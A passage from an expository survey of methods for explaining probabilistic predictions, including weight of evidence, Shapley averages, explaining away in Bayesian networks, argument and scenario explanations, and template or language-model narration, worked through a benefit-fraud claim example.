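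### Averaging over orders

On the balance sheet, the mismatch raises the probability of fraud by 19 percentage points and the new account raises it by nearly 25, although the mismatch is the stronger evidence. The account looks stronger only because it is added second, when the probability is closer to one half and evidence of the same weight changes it more. If the account were added first, it would raise the probability by 9 points and the mismatch would raise it by 35.

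Good thought differences in probability were a bad measure of evidence for a related reason. Going from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to certainty are both rises of a quarter, but the second requires infinitely strong evidence. A rise of a quarter from 0.9 is impossible.

People who want shares in percentage points anyway can average each finding's contribution over all the possible orders. Lloyd Shapley devised this method in the 1950s for dividing a group's earnings among its members, and the explanation tool SHAP applies it to the inputs of a model. The three findings in the benefit claim can be ordered in six ways. The mismatch adds 19.0 points in the two orders where it comes first and 24.8 in the two where it comes last. When it comes second, it adds 35.0 if the account comes first and 11.1 if the employer record does. Its average contribution is 22.3 points. The table compares this with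 the other measures.

| Measure | Address mismatch | New bank account | Matching employer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence, decibans | +7.8 | +4.8 | −3.0 |
| Effect of including it last, percentage points | +24.8 | +18.5 | −16.5 |
| Cross-entropy cost of omission, bits | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Shapley average, percentage points | +22.3 | +13.9 | −9.1 |

The Shapley averages add up to 27.1 points, exactly the rise from 5 to 32 percent. The effects in the second row add up to 26.8, which is close to that rise only by luck. All four measures rank the findings in the same order here, but they give them different relative sizes. For example, the effect of the employer record is less than two fifths that of the mismatch in decibans, but two thirds in the second row.

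The best measure depends on who is asking. The weight of evidence best suits an auditor comparing many claims, because in this model a mismatch contributes 7.8 decibans in every claim, whatever the prior and the other findings. For a claimant who disputes one finding, the posterior without that finding is more useful. The Shapley average suits a reader who wants the whole change in probability divided fairly among the findings, but it does not predict how the probability would change if the office dropped one of them. Dropping the mismatch would lower the probability by 24.8 points, while its Shapley average is 22.3 points.

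The average can be computed exactly when a system uses few facts. Amsterdam's Smart Check used 15, which can come in more than a trillion orders, but the average for each fact depends only on which facts came before it, not in what order, so 32,768 subsets are enough. With Rotterdam's 315 inputs, no computer could go through all the subsets, and the office would have to estimate the average.

### When two findings have one cause

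The office's model still does not account for the fact that moving house can give an honest claimant both an address mismatch and a new bank account. Suppose 40 percent of honest claimants with an address mismatch also have a new account, rather than the 20 percent the office assumes. (The previous section supposed 50 percent.) Assume the two are still independent among fraudulent claimants. Both findings then appear in 36 percent of fraudulent claims and 4 percent of honest ones, so their joint likelihood ratio is 9, not 18.

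There are two equally correct ways to divide the 9:

| Order | Address mismatch | New bank account | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address first | 6 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Account first | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If the office considers the address first, the mismatch has its usual ratio of 6. The new account then adds little, because among claimants with a mismatch it is only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as common for fraudulent claimants as for honest ones. If the office considers the account first, the account has its usual ratio of 3. Of the honest claimants with a new account, 20 percent have a mismatch, so the mismatch then has a ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The claimant could read that her address was four times as important as her bank account, or that they were equally important, depending on which the caseworker typed in first.

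*Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks* (Almond, Madigan and Mosurski, 1997) develops a graphical balance sheet in which, as Šutovský describes it, each finding's weight takes the earlier findings as known, and the user chooses the order. The calculation is right, but a reader who sees a bar for each finding will probably not guess that the order affects the bars' lengths. Good advises people weighing evidence to imagine that it had arrived in a different order, and a display could help them do this by letting them reorder the findings.

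Shapley averaging avoids having to choose an order. Averaging each finding's weight in decibans over both orders gives the address a ratio of about 4.2 and the account about 2.1, which multiply to 9. Removing findings one at a time works less well. The ratio falls from 9 to 3 without the address and to 6 without the account, so the findings get credit for factors of 3 and 1.5. Those multiply to only 4.5, which leaves a factor of 2 credited to neither finding. In the extreme case, the office checks the address against two registers, one of which is a copy of the other. Removing either result then changes nothing, so an explanation based on single omissions would not mention the address at all.

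In a letter, it is probably best to leave the 9 undivided. The office could write that the address and the bank account together multiply the odds of fraud rather than honesty by nine, which is correct whichever is considered first. This wording also suggests to the claimant that a single fact, such as a recent move, might explain both.

The dependence changes the result as well as the shares. With the employer record, the combined ratio is 4.5, the posterior odds are 4.5 to 19 and the probability of fraud is 19.1 percent. That is just under the 20 percent threshold, so the office should have paid.

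Good credits the statistician Herman Rubin with observing that findings are usually independent in the required sense only when both hypotheses are simple. "Honest" is not simple, because it covers both people who have moved and people who have not. Even if the findings were independent within each group, they would be related in the two groups combined.

### Many hypotheses and many findings

The same trouble arises whenever a system chooses among several diseases, because "not flu" is a mixture of all the others. Weights for flu against everything else are also hard to interpret. According to Šutovský, the 1984 diagnostic program NESTOR let users choose between a "compare" command, which set two diagnoses against each other, and a "critique" command, which set one against all the alternatives.

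Alvarez-Melis and colleagues designed a procedure that narrows the field in stages:

1. Choose a group of the remaining classes that includes the predicted one, and contrast it with the rest.
2. Show the prior log odds of the chosen group against the rest.
3. Calculate the weight of each finding, or of each group of related findings, taking those already weighed as known.
4. Add up the weights and display them, leaving out small ones if there are many.
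5. Rule out the rest, and repeat with the chosen group until only the predicted class remains.

An explanation of a flu diagnosis might first show why the illness is probably viral rather than bacterial, and then why flu is more likely than other viruses. If there is no natural grouping, the procedure looks for one that the evidence separates well, and penalizes groups far from half the size of the current set. Halving the set each time would narrow 100,000 diseases to one in about 17 steps, which is still a long explanation, though the reader could stop early.

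An earlier version, *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), includes a breast cancer example. The model used 30 measurements of cells, which the researchers combined into ten groups. It classed one sample as malignant because the cells' concavity and compactness counted very strongly for malignancy, while the prior and the cells' radius and area counted only slightly against it. A list of only the most important findings would have left out the evidence against malignancy.

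The procedure requires the probability of each finding under each class, which many models do not calculate. In that case, the researchers fit a second model to the first one's predictions and take the probabilities from the second. In a test with simulated data, the estimated weights came closer to the true ones as the sample grew. However, both models assumed independent findings, so the test did not cover cases where the second model has the wrong form. For a black-box system, the balance sheet is therefore only approximate.

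Leaving out small weights also needs care. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite Good's rule of thumb of showing only weights above 2 in natural logarithms, a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. None of the findings in the benefit claim would qualify, although together they raise the odds of fraud ninefold. In their tutorial, the researchers also grade evidence by strength and describe ratios below 3 as "not worth mentioning". The employer record falls into that grade because it only halves the odds of fraud, but the claimant would surely think it worth mentioning, since it is the only finding in her favour.

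### Ten practitioners and a third of the tutorial

The ten practitioners from the previous section tried out these explanations during interviews. After a 40-minute tutorial, they examined a model that sorted news articles into six categories using 59 features. They had to say, for example, which aspects of an article had contributed most to the prediction, or why the model had ruled out certain categories.

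Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial. On average, participants spent a third of their tutorial time on that part, and most ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. They still correctly answered the later questions that involved priors, possibly because the tool also displayed the probability of each category. Two people gave wrong answers after confusing a negative weight with a negative value of the feature. Someone reading a benefit letter could similarly take "employer record: −3.0" to mean that there is a problem with the employer record.

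Participants liked the staged explanations, which one participant called a "story of how the prediction was made". Seven participants answered the questions on these explanations accurately. Participants often switched between single features and groups of features. Those in customer-facing jobs tended to answer using the groups, while those with more machine learning experience relied on single features.

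The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that weights of evidence work better than another display. Its participants worked with such models for a living, but beforehand they rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9 out of 7. The trouble with priors suggests that giving the prior its own row on a benefit office's balance sheet is not enough. Adding natural frequencies might help.

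### Evidence without a verdict

A balance sheet of evidence usually accompanies a recommendation, but Tim Miller, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), proposes that a system need not recommend anything. In what he calls evaluative AI, the decision-maker picks a hypothesis to examine, and the system supplies the evidence for and against it. One argument for this approach, in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), is that a system that recommends an answer and then defends it risks pushing users to accept it without question or reject it outright. Weights of evidence suit evaluative AI because their sign shows whether each piece of evidence supports or counts against the hypothesis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows these weights for different skin cancer diagnoses.

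Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people recruited online. Each judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, using six facts about each house and help from a model. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it, a second saw only those weights, and a third saw the weights for all three prices but no prediction. The Brier score in the table measures the error in people's stated probabilities, so lower is better.

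| Result | Prediction and its weights | Weights only | Weights for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

Seeing the evidence for every price made people less likely to accept a wrong prediction and only slightly more likely to reject a correct one, and they took no longer to decide. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing, and those who saw all the evidence drew on it more often than the others.

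The comparison favours the new approach, though, because the researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. On these figures, withholding the prediction avoids about 21 wrong agreements for every 100 wrong predictions and loses about 7 right agreements for every 100 correct predictions. The model would have to be wrong at least a quarter of the time for withholding its prediction to increase the number of correct answers. A good system might be wrong much less often. The evidence alone could also mislead people. For one expensive house, all the weights favoured a medium price, and every participant in that group chose medium.

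The result may also not carry over to the benefit claim because the claim has only two hypotheses, "fraudulent" and "honest". Every weight for one is the same weight against the other, so a second balance sheet would be the first with the signs reversed. With three prices, by contrast, the evidence about "low" does not determine the evidence about "high". Showing evidence for every hypothesis would help more if the office distinguished, say, fraud, a recent move and a clerical error.

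Le and colleagues also suggest that decision-makers could adjust the weights by importance. A clinician might give zero importance to dense hair in a skin image, even if the model treats it as strong evidence. A caseworker who suspected a recent move could multiply the new account's weight by 0.37, which would reduce its ratio from 3 to 1.5 and correct the double counting exactly. But she would have to know how strongly the findings overlap to arrive at 0.37. If she guessed, the total would be neither the model's result nor a sound calculation of her own.

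*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such systems on computational argumentation, which represents a dispute as arguments that support or attack one another. This might give a claimant a more natural way to object to a finding than disputing its weight. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the approach.

A newer experiment, Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), found no gain in accuracy from withholding recommendations. In it, 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The help came from the language model GPT-4 and was right 70 percent of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were about as accurate as the other participants but took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. Because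 the help did not consist of calculated weights, the experiment did not test the balance sheet.

The groups did differ in the kinds of mistakes they made. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present than people who had no AI help, and the shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. AI help without a recommendation produced no clear shift. If caseworkers behave the same way, an office that prints "hold" above its balance sheet could put more honest claims on hold, even though its overall accuracy stays the same.

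## Following the evidence through a Bayesian network

The balance sheet works because every finding in the office's model is linked directly to fraud. Suppose the office now adds the box for moving house, with arrows to the address mismatch and the new bank account. It estimates that 20 percent of honest and fraudulent claimants alike have recently moved. Among honest claimants, 30 percent of movers and 5 percent of the rest have an address mismatch, while 60 percent of movers and 10 percent of the rest have a new account. Each of these findings appears in 60 percent of fraudulent claimants, whether or not they have moved. These figures reproduce the overlap assumed in the previous section, so the probability of fraud is again 19.1 percent.

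The claimant then sends a tenancy agreement showing that she moved in March. Both findings appear together in 18 percent of honest movers and 36 percent of fraudulent claimants, a likelihood ratio of 2. The employer record halves this to 1, so the probability of fraud falls back to the prior of 5 percent. If the office had learned instead that she had not moved, the probability would have risen to 65 percent.

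By itself, moving house has a weight of evidence of zero, since it is equally common among people who commit fraud and people who don't. Once the office knows about the address and the account, the weight becomes −6.5 decibans, because the move is another possible cause of what the office observed. This effect, in which belief in one possible cause falls when another accounts for the observation, is called explaining away.

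The bank account is evidence of fraud, but it is also evidence of a move, which would make the address mismatch less suspicious. The account's likelihood ratio therefore drops from 3 to 1.5 once the mismatch is known. A list of shares would show only the 1.5 and hide the account's effect on how suspicious the mismatch is.

An explanation that follows the paths between variables can show both effects. Evidence passes through an intermediate variable until someone observes that variable, which closes the path. A path through a common effect, where two arrows meet, is instead closed until someone observes the effect or one of its consequences. Fraud and moving house are therefore unrelated until the office notices the mismatch or the new account.

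### Signs and stories

Some of the earliest methods came from listening to people reason. For *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (2013, from work in 1990), Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about a story in which a man named Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold or be allergic to a cat. He notices small paw prints on the furniture, then hears a small dog barking next door. Most people said the paw prints made a cold less likely and the barking made it more likely again.

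Some of them had traced the effect of each clue from one event to the next. Qualitative propagation does this by giving each arrow a plus sign if the cause makes the effect more likely and a minus sign if it makes it less likely. The program multiplies the signs along the path. For the barking, the steps are:

1. Barking is evidence of a dog (plus).
2. A dog accounts for the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely (minus).
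3. A cat makes an allergy more likely (plus), so the allergy becomes less likely along with the cat.
4. An allergy would account for the sneezing, so a less likely allergy makes a cold more likely (minus).

The two minus signs cancel, so barking raises the probability of a cold.

Competing causes do not always have a minus sign between them. Henrion and Druzdzel derive the exact condition for two causes, A and B, that are otherwise unrelated. Once their common effect C has been observed, learning that A is true lowers the probability of B if

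P(C | A and B) × P(C | neither) < P(C | A only) × P(C | B only)

For fraud, moving house and the address mismatch, the left side is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the move explains fraud away. The inequality reverses when an effect needs both causes. For example, if someone sees smoke, evidence of flammable material makes a spark more likely.

Signs don't show how strong an influence is, and they can conflict. In the benefit claim, the new account raises the probability of fraud directly but lowers it through the move and the mismatch, so the combined sign is a question mark. Henrion and Druzdzel avoid this problem by limiting their method to yes-or-no variables and networks in which no two variables are joined by more than one path. Adding the box for moving house breaks that limit. Lacave and Díez describe later work that labels influences as strong or weak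 and lets strong ones override weak ones, but this cannot resolve a conflict between influences of similar strength.

More of the people who thought aloud had compared complete stories. Henrion and Druzdzel's program, QIQ, does the same. It sorts the possible scenarios by whether they include the event in question, lists the most probable in each group and lumps together the remainder, which by default must make up less than 15 percent of the group. It then explains why one scenario is more probable than another by naming the events that differ most. The new version of the benefit claim has four scenarios:

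| Scenario | Probability given the three findings |
|---|---|
| Honest, recently moved | 73% |
| Fraudulent, not moved | 15% |
| Honest, not moved | 8% |
| Fraudulent, moved | 4% |

This is probably the easiest explanation for a claimant to use, because she can see which row describes her and what she would have to prove. It also handles multiple paths without difficulty. But the number of scenarios doubles with each added yes-or-no variable, so the method depends on a few scenarios being much more probable than the rest. Henrion and Druzdzel suggest considering consequences as well as probability when choosing which scenarios to mention, since a doctor may need to hear about an unlikely one in which the patient dies.

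### Chains of reasoning

INSITE, the program that ranks findings by their cost of omission, also looks for the paths that carried the evidence. Suermondt and Cooper (2022), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, say that users typically want an explanation when a result surprises them. They may have missed a conflict among the findings, or may not see how a finding bears on the conclusion at all. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, describe how INSITE chooses its chains:

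1. It lists the chains of variables leading from each important finding to the target.
2. It compares the probabilities of each variable on a chain before and after the evidence. If any variable has barely changed, it drops the chain, on the grounds that little can have passed through.
3. It removes arrows from the remaining chains and recalculates, to find out how much each arrow contributes and in which direction.

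The program highlights the chains that agree with the result, shades the ones that conflict with it, and can describe either in words. Users define "barely changed" by giving a range of posteriors they would treat as the same.

According to Lacave and Díez, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables and arrows. The second step can also go wrong, even in a small network, when two strong influences on a variable cancel out. The variable then does not change, so INSITE drops both chains even though each one matters.

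BANTER, a later program for teaching medical diagnosis, scores each path by the smallest change in any variable on it. It ranks paths from highest score to lowest and breaks ties in favor of shorter paths. In the benefit claim, both paths from the bank account to fraud would score 14 percentage points, because fraud changes less than any other variable on either path. BANTER would then choose the direct path, and the claimant would not learn that her new account also suggests an innocent move. The score measures how much the variables on a path changed, but other paths may have caused those changes.

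Kyrimi and colleagues produce an explanation quickly by not searching for the complete set of chains. The explanation has three levels, and a reader can stop at any of them. In their example, a model predicts that an injured patient is 8.7 times more likely than the average trauma patient to develop a clotting disorder. The first level lists the important findings for and against this prediction, such as blood in the chest and a clear abdominal scan. The second names the unobserved conditions through which those findings affected the prediction, in this case tissue injury and poor blood supply to the tissues. The third describes how each finding affected those conditions. Doctors already think in terms of such conditions, so naming them may be more useful than tracing every arrow.

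### Turning the network into arguments

Lawyers are used to arguments that run from evidence to a conclusion, but the arrows in a Bayesian network usually run from causes to effects. In *Explaining Legal Bayesian Networks Using Support Graphs*, Timmer, Meyer and colleagues redraw the network to suit lawyers. Their method starts with the variable in question and adds its causes, its effects and the other causes of its effects as supporters. It then does the same for each supporter until there is nothing left to add. Each branch keeps a list of forbidden variables so that it can't go from one cause to a shared effect and then to another cause in two ordinary steps. The method uses a separate kind of step for this reasoning between causes, which is known as explaining away.

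The graph needs no evidence, so it can include facts that nobody has checked. Timmer and colleagues show these in grey, as places where an argument might be supported or attacked. In the benefit claim, moving house would appear in grey until the tenancy agreement arrived, so the claimant could see what to send.

Once there is evidence, each branch gets a likelihood ratio. Timmer and colleagues use a textbook case in which Jack is accused of stabbing Lulu. The branch based on a DNA match has a ratio of 498, the branch for Jack being near Lulu's house has 594, and the branch about a witness's possible jealousy has only 1.26. It would be a serious mistake for a juror to multiply the two large ratios and get nearly 300,000, because the DNA match also supports the claim that Jack was nearby and so counts in both branches. Timmer and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the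 contributions of individual findings within a branch.

Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, tries to solve this problem with "factor arguments". He points out that a share of the kind SHAP computes can reveal that bronchitis matters to a patient's breathlessness, but not whether it matters directly or because it suggests smoking and therefore lung cancer. The developed version, in Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, treats each probability table as a rule that turns news about some variables into news about another. It works as follows:

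1. List the simple paths from the findings to the target.
2. Calculate the effect of each path, one table at a time. At each table, divide out what the table would imply without any news, so that only the effect of the evidence is passed on.
3. Compare the effect of several paths together with the product of their separate effects. If the two are close, present the paths as separate arguments, and otherwise join them into one.
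4. Sort the arguments by strength, the log odds they would give someone who started with no preference between the outcomes, and show the strongest first.

In one example, an abnormal chest X-ray suggests either tuberculosis or lung cancer, and a second finding rules out tuberculosis. Together these point strongly to cancer, so the program presents them as one argument. This argument multiplies the odds by about 20 (a strength of 2.98 in natural logarithms). Bronchitis affects breathlessness along two paths that barely interact, so the program can describe them separately. In the benefit claim, a similar test for interaction would join the address and the bank account into one argument because they overlap.

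Readers rated these explanations as more understandable than a rival method's, but the arguments only approximate the network's calculation. Sevilla and colleagues call their formula for each step purely heuristic. They tested it on 200 random cases in each of seven networks, which had 5 to 37 variables. The probabilities implied by the arguments had a rank correlation of at least 0.92 with those from a standard algorithm. However, the average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points, and the method tended to overstate the arguments' strength. It therefore seems good at picking out what matters but poor at explaining close decisions such as the claimant's, whose 19.1 percent is less than one point below the threshold for holding her claim.

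The method also requires a lot of computation. The number of paths grows factorially with the number of variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of paths. Limiting the combinations makes the search feasible but may miss some interactions. Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method for networks of around 20 variables.

### Naming the most probable causes

Another approach is to skip the reasoning and say what probably happened. The most probable explanation is the most likely combination of values for all the unobserved variables, given the findings. In the benefit claim, this is that the claimant is honest and has recently moved, which has a probability of 73 percent. Pearl showed in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs* that the time needed to find this combination grows only in proportion to the size of the network if the network has no loops.

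The answer can depend on which variables the question includes. Henrion and Druzdzel's probabilities for Harry, when he has only sneezed, support three different answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is each cause more likely than not, taken separately? | Yes: cold 52%, cat 53% |
| Which combination of cold, cat and allergy is most probable? | Cat and allergy, no cold (48%, against 47% for a cold alone) |
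| Which combination is most probable if it must also cover the dog, paw prints and barking? | Cold, no cat (38%, against 24% for the best combination with a cat and no cold) |

The first answer suggests that Harry has a cold and is near a cat, but the probability of both is only about 6 percent. Shimony (1991), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Explanation*, warns that using separate probabilities can select inconsistent explanations in this way. The last answer reverses the second, even though the extra variables provide no evidence about Harry's cold until someone observes them. A cat may or may not leave paw prints, so the probability of the explanation with a cat is split between two versions of similar probability, while most of the probability of the explanation without a cat stays in a single version. Shimony calls including too much detail overspecification.

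*Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) allows an explanation to leave variables out. The method scores each candidate by how many times more probable the findings are if it is true than if it is false, and chooses the candidate with the highest score. For the benefit claim, "recently moved" scores 13.1 and "honest and recently moved" scores 11.4, so the method would choose the shorter one. It also handles explaining away. Once the office accepts that the claimant has moved, the findings are exactly as probable with fraud as without it, so adding fraud to the explanation does not raise its score.

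"You recently moved" is a concise explanation of the findings, but it does not tell a claimant whether the office thinks she cheated. If the office applied the score to that question alone, "fraudulent" would get 4.5 and "honest" 0.22, although she is about 81 percent likely to be honest. The score is a likelihood ratio, so reporting it on its own can lead people to neglect the base rate.

### A previous conviction after an acquittal

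Explaining away can make a fact support the opposite conclusion from the one people usually draw. Fenton and Neil (2000), in *The "Jury Observation Fallacy" and the use of Bayesian Networks*, consider a jury that acquits a defendant of a serious crime, after which the public learns that he has a previous conviction for a similar one. They report that most people then doubt the verdict, but under the paper's assumptions, people should become more confident in it.

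Their network has five variables. Guilt makes both a previous conviction and hard evidence more likely. Hard evidence and a previous conviction each make the police more likely to charge someone, and the verdict depends on whether there was a charge and on the hard evidence. The suspect comes from a population of 10,000, and a previous conviction is 1,000 times as common among the guilty as among the innocent. The jury follows the hard evidence 99 percent of the time. The probability of guilt changes as an outside observer learns more:

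| What the observer knows | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| The defendant was charged and tried | 87.9% |
| The jury acquitted him | 7.4% |
| He also has a previous similar conviction | 5.0% |
| He has no such conviction (instead) | 8% |

Learning of the conviction multiplies the odds of guilt by about 0.66. By Fenton and Neil's tables, about 11 percent of guilty people who are charged and acquitted have a previous conviction, compared with about 17 percent of innocent ones, and the factor is the ratio of these two figures. Without hard evidence, the police in this model charge 1 in 50 people who have a previous conviction but only 1 in 100,000 of those who don't. Innocent defendants have usually been charged without hard evidence, so many of them have a record. Guilty defendants who are acquitted were mostly charged because of hard evidence that the jury failed to follow, so their record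 made little difference to whether they were charged.

A list of shares could easily mislead because the conviction is very strong evidence of guilt before anyone is charged, but weak evidence of innocence after the acquittal. An explanation has to mention the charge to account for this change.

Fenton and Neil varied their assumptions to see when the result would reverse. It held even when the jury made mistakes 30 percent of the time. It reversed under only two assumptions, both of which they considered unreasonable. One was that a previous conviction is at least 2,000 times as common among the guilty, and the other was that the police have less than a 1 in 200 chance of charging a previously convicted person without hard evidence. Recalculating from their tables gives less extreme thresholds of roughly 1,500 times and 1 in 80. The original model put that chance at 1 in 50, but this was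 an estimate based on other assumptions, so the conclusion is less secure than they suggest.

This matters for their proposal that courts should show juries the network and its results but not the tables, and should trust experts for the calculation, as they do with DNA evidence. Sparing jurors the arithmetic seems sensible, but withholding the tables does not, because a defendant who wanted to challenge the result would need to know about the 1 in 50.

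### Can people follow the paths?

In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of paths help people answer questions about a network. They recruited people in Britain online and taught them about Bayesian networks with a car battery example. The 124 who passed a test and finished the study then saw two small networks with text explanations, visual ones, both or neither. Each group had 30 to 32 people. Another 55 dropped out, ran out of time or failed the test, so the study leaves out many of those who would have struggled most.

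One network concerned a fictitious skin condition called Dermascare. Using a certain sunscreen suggested that a person had visited a particular beach, which raised the probability of the condition by 32 percentage points. The sunscreen also directly lowered the probability by 4 points. The text explained both paths and then gave the overall effect as a moderate increase of 28 points. The visual version coloured the arrows by the size and direction of their effects and animated the paths one at a time. Nyberg and colleagues avoided the problem of order by measuring each finding's effect with all the other findings already known. For findings that interacted, they showed the effect of one without the other, and then with it.

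All three kinds of explanation helped with three types of question, adding 0.21 to 0.51 marks per question compared with no explanation, where a correct answer earned one mark. The table expresses these results as odds ratios, the odds of a correct answer with an explanation divided by the odds in the group without explanations.

| Question | Text | Visual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a finding change the probability? | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
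| How does one finding alter the effect of another? | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| How much does each path contribute? | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

The combination did better than visuals alone on the first type of question and better than text alone on the third. The other six comparisons between the combination and a single format showed no reliable difference. People who had explanations also rated the system more usable, at 57 to 60 out of 100 on average, compared with 50 for those who had none.

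Participants showed no detectable gain when they had to reason beyond what the explanation covered. One such question asked how the probability of Dermascare would change if they also learned that the person had eaten a certain ice cream. The ice cream was not in the explanation, so participants had to work out that it made a visit to the beach more likely and follow the path from there. With only three questions of this type, the study could have missed a small improvement, but the gain was clearly smaller than for questions about paths the explanation described.

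This is discouraging because affected people often need to reason about a fact the system has not considered. A claimant wondering whether to send her tenancy agreement is in much the same position as the participants who were asked about the ice cream. The correct answers are also weaker evidence of understanding than they look, since participants could read many of them almost directly from the text or the colours.

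The explanations were written by hand, although they followed templates that a program could use. Both networks were small and had only yes-or-no variables, and participants could not enter new findings or look at the probability tables. Most had little or no experience with Bayesian networks beyond the short tutorial, and more training might have helped them with the harder questions. The method describes every arrow on a path and every important interaction, so explanations for larger networks would soon become too long to read.

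## Putting the explanation into words with templates and language models

Nyberg and colleagues wrote the explanations in their experiment by hand, but a benefit office with thousands of claims needs a program to write them. Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*, divide the work into stages: choosing the content, putting it in order and producing the sentences. They found that research on Bayesian networks had concentrated on choosing the content, and that most programs filled gaps in ready-made sentences, known as templates.

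### A letter from a template

Suppose the office uses its original model, with three findings and no box for moving house. It decides to report the prior, the posterior, the threshold, the direction in which each finding counted and the effect of leaving out the strongest one. A template with gaps for the words in italics could produce this letter:

> We start from a *5 percent* chance that any claim is fraudulent. For your claim, our estimate is *32 percent*. We think your claim is probably *honest*, but we hold claims when the estimate is above *20 percent*. *Two* facts raised our estimate: *your address does not match the register* and *your bank account is new*. *One* fact lowered it: *your employer's record matches what you told us*. Without *the address mismatch*, our estimate would have been *7 percent* and we would have *paid your claim*.

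The program needs only a few rules to put the explanation into words. It separates findings with likelihood ratios above 1 from those with ratios below 1, lists the strongest first and looks up a stock phrase for each.

Paths through a network need a more elaborate template. The one that Nyberg and colleagues designed lists the paths from a finding to the target, strongest first, and then gives the overall effect. It has rules for shortening names and for changing "is" to "was" when the finding comes before the target in the network's order. In the version of the benefit model that includes moving house, it could describe the bank account roughly like this:

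> The new bank account directly increases the probability of fraud by *19 points*. It also increases the probability of a recent move, which reduces the probability of fraud by *13 points*. Overall, the new account increases the probability of fraud by *6 points*.

The main advantage of templates is that they take every number straight from the calculation. Two claimants with the same findings get the same text, and the office's lawyers can check the wording once, before anyone receives it.

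The words around the numbers can still mislead. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) showed people a prediction about a car accident with an explanation built from factor arguments. In one scenario, the evidence raised the probability of severe damage from 13 to 55 percent, but the text for one path read "weakly raises the likelihood". "Weakly" described that path alone, while the diagram showed the effect of all the evidence. Several participants noticed mismatches like this. Some also asked why the program had chosen these paths, which the explanation did not cover.

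Templates also tend to produce stiff text. Hennessy and colleagues describe a text for jurors that puts events from different times into the present tense, which makes it harder to follow. Larger models make the texts longer. The 15 facts in Amsterdam's system, for example, form 105 pairs that might interact. Claimants can't ask a letter questions, such as which register the office means, so the template helps only if its designer thought of them.

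### Language models as narrators

Developers of early explanation programs wanted dialogue but lacked the technology for it, according to Hennessy and colleagues. Large language models now provide that technology. The cautious way to use one is to have it put into words what another program has calculated. EXPLINGO, a system MIT News described in 2024, uses a language model only to turn a finished SHAP explanation into readable text. One of its developers said this limits the opportunity to introduce inaccuracies.

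Other systems give the language model more to do. In *DiagnoLLM* (2025), a neural network calculates the probability of Alzheimer's disease, and a separate method picks the five most influential facts. The language model then writes one report for clinicians and another for patients. It also adds a yes-or-no decision and recommends next steps, neither of which the other programs have calculated. *Clinically Explainable Prediction of Immunotherapy Response Integrating Radiomics and Clinico-Pathological Information* (2025) combines a Bayesian network with GPT-4 to describe how a lung cancer patient is likely to respond to treatment. The system ranks the facts by how similar their numerical representations are to that of the network's diagram, rather than by how much they changed the patient's probability, so fluent text could still emphasise the wrong facts.

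In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) took 20 questions that people had asked about loan and diabetes predictions and compared the original template answers with new ones from a GPT-4 model that had the computed explanation in its instructions. Nine experts and eleven laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5, though some did not rate every answer.

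| Average rating | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Usefulness | 2.9 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Factual correctness | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The experts rated the language model's explanations as less correct than the templates', while the laypeople saw no significant difference. The gap was widest for explanations of how much each fact had contributed, where the experts gave the templates 4.6 and the language model 2.4. The researchers had reversed the direction of the bars in a chart to make it easier for people to read, and the language model sometimes interpreted them the usual way despite its instructions. The correctness ratings are not very reliable, because the experts hardly agreed with one another. Some of the templates were badly written, which made the language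 model look better on the other two measures.

### A chat assistant for breadmaking

In *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization*, Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues (2025) tested a language model as a way to explain a Bayesian network to people with a professional interest in it. The network described French breadmaking and drew on 287 observations of 27 measurements, such as the stickiness of the dough. Users could change the network's arrows, estimate the effect of one variable on another or test whether two variables were independent. A chat assistant based on GPT-4 summarised the results and answered questions.

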